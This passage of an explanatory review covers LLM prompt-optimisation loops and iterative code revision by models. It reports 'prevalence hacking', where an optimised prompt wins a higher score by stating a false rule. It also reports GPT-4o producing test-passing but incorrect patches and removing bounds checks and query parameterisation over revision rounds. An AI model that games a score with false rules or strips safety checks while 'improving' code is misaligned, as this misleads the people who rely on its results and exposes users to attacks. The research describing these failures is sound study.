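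In the central test, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. They marked the next option as correct for the science questions, drew a random answer for the puzzles, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers. Gradient descent on these labels would move a network away from the right answers. Yet none of the twelve comparisons between correct and wrong labels showed a significant loss of accuracy. The result was the same in twelve more comparisons, where a model wrote the evaluation and the labels were used only to train that model's prompt.

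How much this proves depends on statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between runs, the power was 79% for each naive comparison and only 12% for each validated one. The validated comparisons would usually miss even a large loss, so their results are close to uninformative. The naive comparisons are better evidence, but they could also miss a smaller loss. In the naive runs that used the full gradient-like procedure, correct labels did slightly better on all three datasets, with one-sided p-values of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.26, or about 0.21 when combined by Fisher's method. Chance could easily produce this pattern, though a small benefit from correct labels remains possible.

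Removing the labels had a clearer effect, but only on Web of Lies, where accuracy fell significantly under naive acceptance (p < 0.0001 for the gradient-like procedure). The researchers' explanation for the wrong-label result may also explain why missing labels seemed to do more harm than wrong ones. They think revision mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step, staying within the length limit or not answering "unknown", and seldom incorporates lessons from particular questions. The critic may need only a definite answer, even a wrong one, to detect that the model answers "unknown" too often, and it wouldn't have one if the label were missing.

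The gradient-like procedure, which uses three separate calls as TextGrad does, made little difference compared with a simpler version that gave the evaluated answers to one call and asked for a better prompt. The three-call procedure did significantly better on Web of Lies under naive acceptance (p = 0.0037), but the other five comparisons showed no significant difference. The simpler version may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic.

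Feedback based on the model's actual outputs still helped, even though the correctness of the labels apparently mattered little. When the researchers told a model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or answers, accuracy rose on the science questions and the arithmetic. The gradient-like procedure did better than this baseline on the arithmetic under both acceptance rules, and on Web of Lies under naive acceptance.

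### A hundred rounds on thirty questions

A neural network trained for long enough on a few examples memorises them. Its score on those examples keeps rising while its score on new ones levels off or falls. Melcer and colleagues tested for this overfitting by running the loop for 100 rounds, or ten passes through the 30 training questions, in each of five trials per dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When they used wrong labels, the loop never learned the wrong answers.

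*STEVE* gives an example in which feedback on hard questions first raised accuracy to 88.9%, but after twelve steps the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The longer prompt included procedures for hard cases, such as listing and categorising every object before counting, which were unnecessary for a question about a few apples.

The two findings are compatible. Strictly, overfitting requires a rising score on the training examples, which Melcer and colleagues didn't see. A prompt that accumulates rules can get worse on ordinary questions whether or not it gets better on the hard ones. The models also differ, since STEVE's main experiments used the prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may follow long instructions less reliably. Neither result means that a developer can safely leave a loop running. A plateau after the first pass suggests that 90 further rounds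 added very little.

Melcer and colleagues warn that they used one model and one implementation, saw high variance between runs, and didn't test code. Earlier work on the score-based method OPRO found gains over many more steps. Melcer and colleagues suspect that newer models write a fairly complex prompt in the first round, leaving less for later rounds to add.

### How a false rule raised accuracy

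One of the best prompts for Web of Lies succeeded because of a false claim, which Melcer and colleagues traced to its source. The puzzles consist of statements such as "Alice says that Bob is lying", and the model has to decide whether each of three people tells the truth. Sometimes the statements don't settle this for a person, and the correct answer is "unknown". Such cases are uncommon, and the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

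In the run that produced this prompt, a model graded each solution from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct answer. The answer key served only to improve the grader's prompt. The false rule began with a puzzle about three people, Raymond, Murphy and Sima.

| Step | Text produced | Accuracy of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | "Unknown" for all three people | Wrong for two of them |
| Grader's evaluation | All three tell the truth, so the score is 0 | False, since one person's status is indeterminate |
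| Feedback on the answers | The solutions gave up too early, and the puzzles have definite answers | The first part is right, the second is false |
| Feedback on the prompt | The prompt should stress that the puzzles have definite answers | False |
| Editor's new prompt | The puzzles have definite answers, so avoid a premature "unknown" | Repeats the false rule |
| Prompt two rounds later | The puzzles "ALWAYS" have definite answers, and the model "MUST" determine each person's status | States the false rule without exception |

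The rule became stricter between the feedback and the final prompt. The feedback on the answers allowed "unknown" after an exhaustive search. The final prompt kept that phrase in places, but also stated that the people in the question always have a status the model can determine, which rules out the exception.

To find out what made the prompt work, the researchers tested each of its eight sections alone and then removed each in turn. The section that banned giving up had a marked effect on accuracy. The prompt raises the score by forbidding the rare answer, which the researchers call *prevalence hacking*.

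A model that follows the prompt must fail every puzzle where at least one of the three people has an indeterminate status, including the puzzle the rule came from. Its overall score can still rise. Suppose 10 out of 100 puzzles contain an "unknown", and with the old prompt the model solves 8 of those and 30 of the other 90. If it solves none of the 10 but 50 of the 90 with the new prompt, accuracy rises from 38% to 50%.

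The feedback was partly right, because the model did give up too easily. Following it improved one criterion, reaching a definite answer when there is one, but sacrificed another, recognising when there is none. It was therefore insufficient as general advice for solving the puzzles. Validated acceptance was in use during this run but didn't stop the rule, because the validation score also gives more weight to the common cases.

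When the critic saw the answer key, its feedback had to allow for the puzzles where "unknown" was correct. The resulting prompts typically gave a softer, more accurate instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model followed this only partly and still gave up early, so it scored lower than with the false instruction, which had compensated for that tendency.

A neural network trained by gradient descent on correct labels could also learn to favour common answers, but it would learn that bias in proportion to how often each answer occurs in the labels. This prompt's bias came from a grader's mistake about one puzzle, which the editor turned into a universal rule.

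### Feedback with a direction

The case for comparing written feedback to a gradient began with the more modest claim that some feedback reveals more than other feedback about what to change next. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024), which reports work from the summer of 2023, distinguishes directional from non-directional feedback. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional because it identifies the temperature and which way it should change. "The temperature is not quite right" is non-directional because it identifies the temperature but leaves open whether to heat or cool the coffee. A rating of the coffee identifies neither the feature to change nor the direction.

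Even a comment that the drink is too hot gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so the next cup may be too cold and the customer then has to complain again. A few complaints can be enough to find the right temperature because it is a single number, but an editor revising a prompt may change something else each time.

The researchers first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numerical problems, where the best answer and a good direction are both known. The models had ten steps to find the lowest point of a function of two variables. With directional feedback, the models were given the derivative. With non-directional feedback, they were told only which variable to change. Both kinds of feedback helped. After ten steps, the models' answers were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step size. GPT-4 ended further from the optimum than GPT-3.5, possibly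 because each model chose its own step size and had so few steps.

This shows that a language model can use a gradient it is given, but not that a critic's comments contain one, because the feedback here was calculated as a derivative. In a third condition, closer to ordinary revision, a model looked at past attempts and their scores and wrote its own suggestions. These worked better than no feedback but not as well as the derivative.

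In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues revised prompts for writing poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables per line. A program counted the syllables and reported whether a line needed more or fewer. The score was the fraction of correct lines, and it never went down from one accepted prompt to the next because the loop used validated acceptance. Feedback about direction made a good candidate more likely but did not guarantee one.

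### Feedback Descent in theory

*Feedback Descent*, from November 2025, makes the most ambitious case for the analogy but says that feedback is "not a literal gradient". In each round, an editor receives the best draft so far with all earlier comments and writes a new version. An evaluator compares the two drafts, picks a winner and explains its choice in a comment. The new version replaces the old one only if it wins, but the comment is kept either way.

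The theory treats a draft as a point $z$ in a numerical space with a score $r(z)$. Written feedback becomes a direction $v_t$ that, on average, is proportional to the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t \mid z_t] = \alpha\,\nabla r(z_t), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Individual comments may deviate from this average. The constant $\sigma$ limits the size of their deviations relative to the gradient. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the current score and the best possible one, then with the right step size

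$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1} \mid z_t] \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L(\alpha^2 + \sigma^2)}\Big)\,\Delta_t,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, as before, and $\mu$ measures how steep the score stays while the draft is far from the best one. Suppose $\mu/L = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Without noise, the bound guarantees that 44 steps remove 99% of the gap on average. With $\sigma = 3$ it takes about 460.

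The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, which gives feedback an advantage over random search when there are many dimensions. The paper proves that if a search only draws random candidates and keeps the best, the gap on a simple bowl-shaped problem shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $d$ the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, halving the gap takes roughly a thousand times as many candidates. The advantage of feedback shrinks if each comment covers only one dimension, chosen at random, because the number of steps then grows in proportion to $d$. A critic that names one fault at a time is probably closer to this case.

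The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The score changes smoothly as the draft moves through the space.
- There are no false peaks, so the slope is zero only where the score is at its maximum.
- Feedback points along the gradient of the overall score on average.
- The step size suits the problem and the noise.

The last assumption can't be met with text because nobody can set the step size. The third assumes most of what is in dispute. A comment that is true about one criterion but harmful to the whole violates it, because the comment points away from the gradient of the overall score. If a critic systematically makes such comments, averaging many of them doesn't help. The paper presents the theory as motivation and claims no guarantee for real text.

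### Feedback Descent in practice

The paper's longest runs were for designing drug molecules, which can be written as strings of characters. The goal was a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein and resembles a usable drug. The score subtracted a penalty for poor drug-likeness from the simulated binding strength. The loop started from three simple molecules and ran for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins.

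Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a blog post about the method, shows what the feedback adds to the score. One molecule has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, so its score is $6.8 - 10(1 - 0.824) = 5.04$. Another binds better, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness of 0.714 lowers its score to 4.24. According to the feedback, the second molecule has a basic amine, a chemical group that can attach to the protein, and the first has none, which may explain the difference in binding. From this, a chemist could suggest keeping the first molecule's frame and adding an amine, an edit they couldn't work out from the two scores alone.

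*Feedback Descent* compared its full method with versions that withheld or corrupted the comments, and with TextGrad, which bases each revision only on the latest molecule.

| Method | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Verdict on which molecule is better, without comments | 8.17 |
| Many independent attempts without feedback | 8.13 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

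For comparison, the best molecules in a database of about 260,000 average 9.89. Feedback Descent beat the database's best molecule on three of the six proteins. Stanford AI Lab reports that it also needed 3.8 times fewer simulations on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules.

The most informative control shuffled the comments, which kept the loop and the style of the feedback but removed its connection to the molecule. The results were worse than with no feedback. The comparison with TextGrad is harder to interpret because Feedback Descent has a longer memory and keeps the best molecules, and either difference could explain its lead. Shuffling only some of the comments also had uneven effects. On two of the three proteins tested, shuffling half of them did less harm than shuffling a quarter.

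The results were much less dramatic in the paper's prompt experiments, where Feedback Descent scored higher than the evolutionary method GEPA in four of eight comparisons and lower in the other four. The instruction-following runs lasted 10 or 15 rounds, so the evidence for improvement over 1,000 steps comes only from the molecule experiments.

### Which part of the analogy survives

Like a gradient, written feedback can give a direction, in the everyday sense that a comment can identify what to change and which way. But it doesn't guarantee that a small enough step will improve the whole. Written edits have no measure of size or angle, so an editor can't deliberately keep a step small or work out how an edit that helps one criterion will affect another.

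Whether written feedback gives a useful direction also depends on what the comment describes. Shuffling the comments ruined the search for molecules, but giving the critic wrong labels did no detectable harm to prompts. This is probably because a comment on a molecule describes the object the simulator will score, and chemistry software supplies many of the facts in the comment. A label for one training question is only indirectly relevant to a prompt that has to work on other questions. The tests also corrupted different things, because a critic with a wrong label could still read the model's actual answer and find real faults in it.

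A result from a neighbouring task suggests caution about assuming that code behaves like molecules, even though a failed test concerns the very program under revision. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had models write software tests and measured how many faulty programs the tests caught. A placebo version of the feedback kept the history and a rough signal of progress but left out the details of what had worked. Real feedback scored 0.13 percentage points higher than the placebo with one model and 0.50 lower with another, and both confidence intervals included zero. A second comparison found a gain of 1.99 points for the first model, with a confidence interval that narrowly excluded zero. The placebo analysis was not planned in advance, and it doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

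When scores rise reliably, it is often because the method selects among several candidates. Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove a version of this for a method in which a critic proposes several edits, predicts which result will do best and moves in that direction. Under regularity conditions, this choice acts like a step along the gradient of a function that rewards both high expected scores and uncertainty. The gradient-like behaviour comes from combining sampling with selection, so no single comment has to behave like a gradient.

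Melcer and colleagues found a similar effect in the Web of Lies setting with a model as grader. They compared 40 naive runs with 15 validated runs at each setting from one to five candidates per round. Validated runs with five candidates did significantly better than naive runs (p = 0.0014), but those with one candidate did not (p = 0.44). The benefit in this setting seems to have come from more chances to find a good prompt, because a benefit that came mainly from rejecting bad edits should have appeared with one candidate. But the 100-round naive runs also had many chances and still levelled off early, so losing good prompts may matter too.

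## Why does one prompt struggle to satisfy several criteria at once?

The same difficulty arises when one neural network has to learn several tasks. Each task has its own gradient, and a step that helps one task can harm another. Unlike written feedback, gradients are numerical, so a programmer can detect the conflict before taking the step and can often remove it.

### How PCGrad removes a conflict

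Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative, which means that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Their method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1.$$

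In the earlier two-variable example, the gradients of the two criteria are $(1, -2)$ and $(-2, 1)$. Their inner product is −4 and each has a squared length of 5, so PCGrad adds 0.8 times the other gradient to each:

$$g_1' = (1, -2) + 0.8\,(-2, 1) = (-0.6, -1.2), \qquad g_2' = (-2, 1) + 0.8\,(1, -2) = (-1.2, -0.6).$$

Following $g_1'$ raises the first criterion by 1.8 and leaves the second unchanged, and following $g_2'$ does the reverse. Following their sum, $(-1.8, -1.8)$, therefore raises both.

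The sum of the two original gradients, $(-1, -1)$, would also have raised both criteria. Projection matters when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the first criterion is measured on a scale three times as large, so its gradient is $(3, -6)$.

| Gradients | Step | Change in first criterion | Change in second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -2)$ and $(-2, 1)$ | Plain sum: $(-1, -1)$ | +1 | +1 |
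| $(1, -2)$ and $(-2, 1)$ | PCGrad: $(-1.8, -1.8)$ | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| $(3, -6)$ and $(-2, 1)$ | Plain sum: $(1, -5)$ | +33 | −7 |
| $(3, -6)$ and $(-2, 1)$ | PCGrad: $(-3, -4.2)$ | +16.2 | +1.8 |

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient also dominates and the slopes change quickly, because the training step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients indicate. In their experiments on reinforcement learning with several tasks, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

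PCGrad has limits even with numerical gradients. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and training stops, possibly short of the best result. With three or more tasks, the outcome depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad picks at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove where it ends up. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the weight of each task from step to step. In the last row of the table, the weights are about 1.3 for the first criterion and 3.4 for the second.

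### Why advice can't be projected

*When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) gives an example of two comments on a prompt for grading summaries: "Make the coherence rubric more specific" and "simplify the fluency criteria". PCGrad, which subtracts the conflicting part of one numerical gradient from another, can't be applied to these comments because text has no inner product. A weight of 3.4 on the second comment would also have no definite meaning to an editor.

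A program could turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and project the embeddings. Darshan and Divekar mention this as a possible direction, provided that the embeddings are meaningful for this purpose. But the inner product of two embeddings usually measures how similar the texts are, whereas the inner product of two gradients predicts how a step for one task will affect the other. "Add the refund conditions" and "cut the reply to 80 words" could have similar embeddings because both concern a reply about refunds, although one edit adds text and the other removes it. The program would also have to turn the projected numbers back into advice.

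An editor can still find a compromise, such as stating the refund conditions in one short sentence. But it has to find one by writing a new draft, and the effect on each criterion shows up only when the script runs that draft.

### A judge prompt for four qualities of summaries

Darshan and Divekar tested what happens when a loop has to improve one prompt on several criteria. They used SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source article. The prompt asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to rate the summaries on the same four qualities. Initially, the instruction for each quality was "Rate from 1 to 5", and the loop could change only these four instructions.

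The researchers scored the prompt by Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' on 480 summaries, averaged over the four criteria. A correlation of 1 means the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

Three calls to a larger model, Qwen3-235B, revised the prompt. The first compared the ratings with the experts' and described the errors, the second turned these descriptions into suggested edits, and the third rewrote the instructions. Each call could handle the criteria separately (S) or combined (C), so each mode has a three-letter name. In SSC, for example, the first two calls handled one criterion at a time, and the third received the suggestions for all four criteria together. For comparison, the researchers also tuned four separate prompts, one per criterion.

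Every configuration ran three times, for 12 rounds each time. Half used naive acceptance, and the others rejected a rewrite if it increased the average rating error on 100 further examples.

| Mode | Focus of the feedback (1 to 10) | Start and best, validated | Start and best, naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate prompts | 9.0 | 0.274, 0.305 | 0.269, 0.284 |
| SSS | 9.0 | 0.284, 0.284 | 0.283, 0.283 |
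| SSC | 9.0 | 0.289, 0.289 | 0.283, 0.291 |
| SCC | 3.7 | 0.282, 0.282 | 0.282, 0.282 |
| CCC | 3.7 | 0.285, 0.296 | 0.287, 0.287 |

(The focus scores are averages for the first three modes together and for the last two.)

In six of the ten configurations, no round beat the starting prompt. The "best" figures are the highest average over the start and all 12 rounds, so they don't reflect declines, some of which were large. Under SSC with naive acceptance, for example, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh round. The small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. All four joint modes began with the same prompt, yet its correlation ranged from 0.282 to 0.289. The largest gain for a joint prompt, 0.012 under CCC, wasn't statistically significant.

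The loop did find prompts that were better on one criterion or another. Darshan and Divekar tracked this with the hypervolume, which measures the range of trade-offs covered by all the prompts found so far. It rose from 2.712 to 2.900 under validated CCC, though it can't fall, because every new prompt is added to the collection. A user who needs one prompt for all four qualities gains little from a collection of prompts that each do well on only some of them.

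The correlations also don't measure how often all four ratings of the same summary were correct. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. On open-ended questions, the best model chose the right answer for 69.7% of individual criteria on average, but it was right on every criterion of a question only 32.8% of the time.

### Diluted feedback

Darshan and Divekar identify two mechanisms, the first of which operates during revision. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade how closely each piece of feedback focused on one criterion. The average grade was 9.0 out of 10 when the second call suggested edits for one criterion at a time, but 3.7 when it handled all four together. Advice on consistency lost the most focus, scoring about 2.5, while advice on coherence scored about 5. The researchers suspect that a critic covering four criteria resorts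 to general remarks about good writing, which share much of their vocabulary with coherence.

The same model graded how well the editor had followed the feedback. The average grades were between 7.8 and 8.8 in every mode, so the problem is unlikely to be that the editor ignored the feedback. The editor put the general advice into the prompt about as readily as the specific advice.

The measured drop in focus may be larger than the loss of useful advice. The grading instructions give the lowest mark to feedback that is generic or mostly addresses other criteria. If a comment gave precise advice on all four criteria, three quarters of it would concern criteria other than the one being graded, so it could get a low mark without being vague. The differences between criteria suggest that this doesn't fully explain the drop, but a model assigned all the grades, and human grades would be needed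 to determine how much of the advice became generic.

Dilution alone also doesn't explain the flat results. SSS and SSC hardly improved even though their feedback was focused, while CCC made the largest gain of the joint modes with diluted feedback.

### Interfering instructions

The second mechanism operates when the model uses the finished prompt. Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each criterion from all the separate runs and put the four into one prompt. They chose the instructions by their results on the test summaries, which should have favoured the combined prompt. The project website, *When Gradients Collide* (2026), lists the correlations for the validated runs.

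| Prompt | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain starting prompt | 0.366 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.256 | 0.284 |
| Tuned instructions, used separately | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
| Best tuned instructions, combined | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.220 |

The researchers tried six combined prompts, using three ways of choosing the best instruction and runs with and without validation. All six scored below the starting prompt, which was four copies of "Rate from 1 to 5". Their averages ranged from 0.120 to 0.232.

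Consistency is the clearest case of advice that worked separately but failed in a combined prompt. Separate tuning raised it from 0.256 with the plain prompt to 0.363, the largest improvement of any criterion, but it fell to 0.105 when the tuned instructions were combined. For fluency and relevance, the tuned instructions were no better than the plain joint prompt even when the model used them separately.

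Darshan and Divekar attribute the interference mainly to unequal length. The fluency instruction had grown to roughly 800 words, while the relevance instruction still had about four. They argue that the model gives too much weight to the long instruction and too little to the short one. If so, relevance should have fallen most, but it was the only criterion that improved in the combined prompt, from 0.168 to 0.257. The explanation fits fluency better, since fluency fell less than coherence or consistency. Researchers could test it directly by shortening the fluency instruction and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

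The total number of rules may matter, as well as how unevenly the prompt divides them. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) estimates how many rules a model can receive before its chance of following them correctly falls to 50%. The estimate was about 36 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. An 800-word instruction could use up much of that capacity on a single criterion.

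Another possible cause is that the model has to rate all the criteria in one reply. Human raters show a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others, and language models show related effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore follows earlier recommendations to judge each criterion in a separate call. But rating four qualities together did no visible harm at the start of the SummEval experiment. The plain joint prompt scored 0.282 to 0.289, and the plain separate prompts scored 0.269 and 0.274. Problems appeared with the longer instructions.

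### The same test with a stronger model

Darshan and Divekar repeated the revision experiment with DeepSeek V4, and this time every mode improved. The joint prompts reached correlations of 0.409 to 0.429, compared with 0.403 for the separately tuned prompts. They improved even though the grader still rated feedback on several criteria as much less focused, with an average grade of 4.25 compared with 8.78 for feedback on one criterion.

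The researchers conclude, more pessimistically, that the stronger model doesn't close the gap between tuning for one criterion and tuning for several, because the joint prompts improved less steeply over the rounds. That may be true of the improvement, but a user would care more about the level the prompts reached, and the joint prompts reached a slightly higher one. With three runs per configuration, a lead of 0.006 to 0.026 is weak evidence that joint tuning is better, but it is still a serious problem for the claim that one prompt can't be tuned for several criteria.

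The evidence for interference is strongest for a small model following long instructions. All the experiments used one dataset with four criteria, so they don't show whether the problem grows with the number of criteria.

### Different errors within one criterion

Feedback can contain incompatible requests even when there is only one criterion. In *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) revised prompts for marking short written answers, using agreement with a human marker as the criterion. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model may give 1 to an answer that deserves 0, which calls for a stricter rule, or 0 to an answer that deserves 1, which calls for a more lenient one. A critic that receives both errors in the same batch tends to write a weak rule somewhere in between, which Chu and colleagues call *rule dilution*. Darshan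 and Divekar present their first mechanism as the same effect across criteria.

Chu and colleagues' system, CARO, groups the errors by the correct mark and the mark given, then collects separate feedback on the most common kinds. In one example, 25 of 42 errors were answers worth 0 that had received 1. The critic was given samples of these errors, some borderline answers that had been marked correctly, and the number of errors of each kind. Its feedback attributed the errors to the model giving credit for phrases such as "some understanding", and proposed a mark of 0 for vague remarks without analysis.

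That rule addresses a real fault, but it could push answers that deserve a score of 1 down to 0. Chu and colleagues call it *mode interference* when moving the boundary to fix one kind of error increases another. CARO therefore instructs the critic to predict side effects and the editor to keep its fix compatible with the fixes for other errors.

The researchers compared CARO with GradeOpt, which bases its feedback on mixed errors. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini for marking and revision and ran three times per task. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy was 0.78 for CARO and 0.70 for GradeOpt. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 for CARO and 0.47 for GradeOpt. CARO needed about 8,000 model calls per task, while GradeOpt needed 40,000.

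Accuracy sometimes overstates performance. In one category of physics answers, CARO's accuracy was 0.90 and GradeOpt's was 0.27, but kappa was close to zero for both. CARO's revised prompt probably led the model to give nearly everyone the most common mark, much as the false rule about "unknown" did for the logic puzzles.

CARO also differs from GradeOpt in other ways, such as how it chooses examples, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of separating errors. A comparison within CARO comes closer. In each round, CARO tried rules for single kinds of error alongside a merged set that covered all of them, with priorities and instructions for resolving conflicts. A single-error rule produced the best final prompt in 93% of cases. However, CARO could generate up to four single-error rules for each merged set, and with four, a random choice would pick a single-error rule 80% of the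 time. The final prompts could also contain fixes for several errors, because each round built on the prompts kept from the last. The result therefore supports adding fixes one at a time and testing each, rather than fixing only one error.

*AgentGrad* (2026) applies a similar idea to multi-agent systems. It argues that random batches mix unrelated failures and give the editor no coherent direction. A model therefore groups similar comments first, then writes one general comment for each group. The suggested minimum group size cycles through five, three and one, so the focus shifts between broad patterns and individual faults.

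Separating feedback too finely can also cause failures. *CROP* (2026) revises prompts to make answers both accurate and short. When each round used feedback from a single example, the editor often focused on length and deleted the instructions that made the model reason. One resulting prompt included "Simply provide the final sum." With 128 examples per round, the feedback covered both reasoning errors and wordiness, and the prompt became shorter without losing the reasoning.

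But larger batches don't always help. *C-MOP* (2026) found that increasing the batch from 4 to 128 examples gave a gain of more than 8%, but larger batches gave no further gain. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) put all available examples into every round, and performance declined once there were more than 50. The best size probably depends on how much text the critic can use well. *CROP*'s failure has a more specific cause. A single wordy but correct answer gives the critic a reason to recommend brevity but doesn't show how much accuracy the shorter prompt will lose.

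## What is lost when a model revises code round after round?

Losses are easier to see in code than in prompts because a script can run the same tests on a program after every revision. If a test passed before a revision and fails after it, the revision has caused a *regression*, meaning it broke something the earlier draft did correctly. But a failed test shows only a symptom, so the model still has to work out the cause, and the evidence can be misleading.

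Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, tested language models on 200 regressions from public Java and Python projects. In one Java program, the failing test was named `leftInputUnclosed`. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, either deleted the line that closes the input stream or put a condition around it. The correct fix was to call `flush()` instead of `close()` on the output side. Flushing a stream sends any data still waiting in it but leaves the stream open.

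The test's name was a reasonable clue, since it suggests that the input should stay open and the code contained a line that closed it. But a test's name describes the behaviour its author wanted to check, and the fault may be in a different line. The test result correctly showed that the program was broken, but GPT-4o misinterpreted it, and another round with the same test name would provide the same misleading clue.

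Two of the researchers sorted 59 of GPT-4o's failed repairs by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 26 | GPT-4o changed the input line instead of the output line |
| Tests too weak to expose the error | 14 | It corrected one calculation but deleted a neighbouring block that no test ran |
| Information missing from the prompt | 12 | It invented classes that the project didn't have, and nearly all of its 50 attempts failed to compile |
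| Excessive changes | 7 | It added six checks where the program needed one |

### Patches that pass the tests and break something else

In the most successful setup, GPT-4o saw the faulty code, the failing test and the earlier change that had introduced the bug, and it could try again after each failure. It produced patches that passed all the tests for 107 of the 200 bugs, but only 39 of these patches were correct, so nearly two thirds of the patches that a test-based loop would have accepted were wrong.

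One of the wrong patches was for a ZIP library that had started to read only the first of six entries in an archive. A developer had recently added an early exit for entries with a compressed size of zero, to prevent errors when reading certain files. GPT-4o correctly traced the failure to this exit and proposed removing it. That let the library read all six entries, but it also removed the protection against those errors. The developer's own fix kept the exit but narrowed it, because some valid ZIP entries record their real size later in the file.

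The feedback in this case helped with one problem: the test showed that five entries were missing, and the patch restored them. It was not enough to meet the whole goal because no test covered the files that the exit was meant to handle. GPT-4o's prompt included the description of the earlier change, so the model had some evidence of why the exit existed.

A repair can also add too much. In a program that decodes position messages, the correct fix was a single check that enough bytes remained before one of the reads. GPT-4o put checks around four reads. If a message was cut short, one of the new checks skipped reading the timestamp, and the next instruction read part of it as the device's status. The patch passed because no test used a shortened message.

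Information about the code's history still helped on balance. When Ho and colleagues left the earlier change out of the prompt, GPT-4o correctly repaired 24 bugs instead of 39. The share of passing patches that were correct also fell, from 36% to 27%.

### Ten rounds of "improvement"

Security is easy to lose in this way because a program with a missing safety check still works for ordinary users. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten C and Java programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 revised versions. No person corrected the code between rounds. After each round, human reviewers and static analysers (tools that search code for known faults without running it) looked for security vulnerabilities.

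The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one run, GPT-4o was told to make a memory function more efficient, and in the first round it removed the bounds checks that prevented writing outside the allotted memory. In another run, GPT-4o received only general requests to improve some database code. By the second round, it had simplified the queries and dropped the mechanism that keeps a user's input separate from the database command. By the fourth, it was building queries by joining strings, which can let an attacker run database commands by typing them into an input field.

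In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 short programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four instructions, giving 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, Semgrep, a static analyser, found more vulnerabilities in the final program than in the original.

| Instruction in every round | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that ended with more vulnerabilities in Chen and colleagues |
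|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, with no further detail | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Asking for better security worked best in both experiments but didn't prevent the losses. Shukla and colleagues found a net improvement in 27% of the security-focused rounds, mostly among the first three. In these rounds, GPT-4o added input validation, error handling and checks for missing values. In later rounds, it often cancelled the gains by introducing subtler faults, such as replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or adding layers of encryption that didn't fit together properly.

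Some of the rise in vulnerabilities was probably unavoidable. The ten original programs had passed a security review with no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only go up. A program with more features also has more places for faults, and Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased with the complexity of the code (a correlation of 0.64). Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.07 to 0.16) between the amount of code changed and the loss of security. The two results are compatible because complexity and the number of changed lines are different measures.

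The direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. The abstract by Shukla and colleagues reports 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but their results don't include the counts behind this number. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a whole chain counts as worse if it gains a single low-severity warning. Their rates for the four instructions are also hard to reproduce, because 28.6% of 24 chains per instruction would be 6.9 chains, and the four rates average 41.0% instead of 43.7%.

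### A deleted validation function

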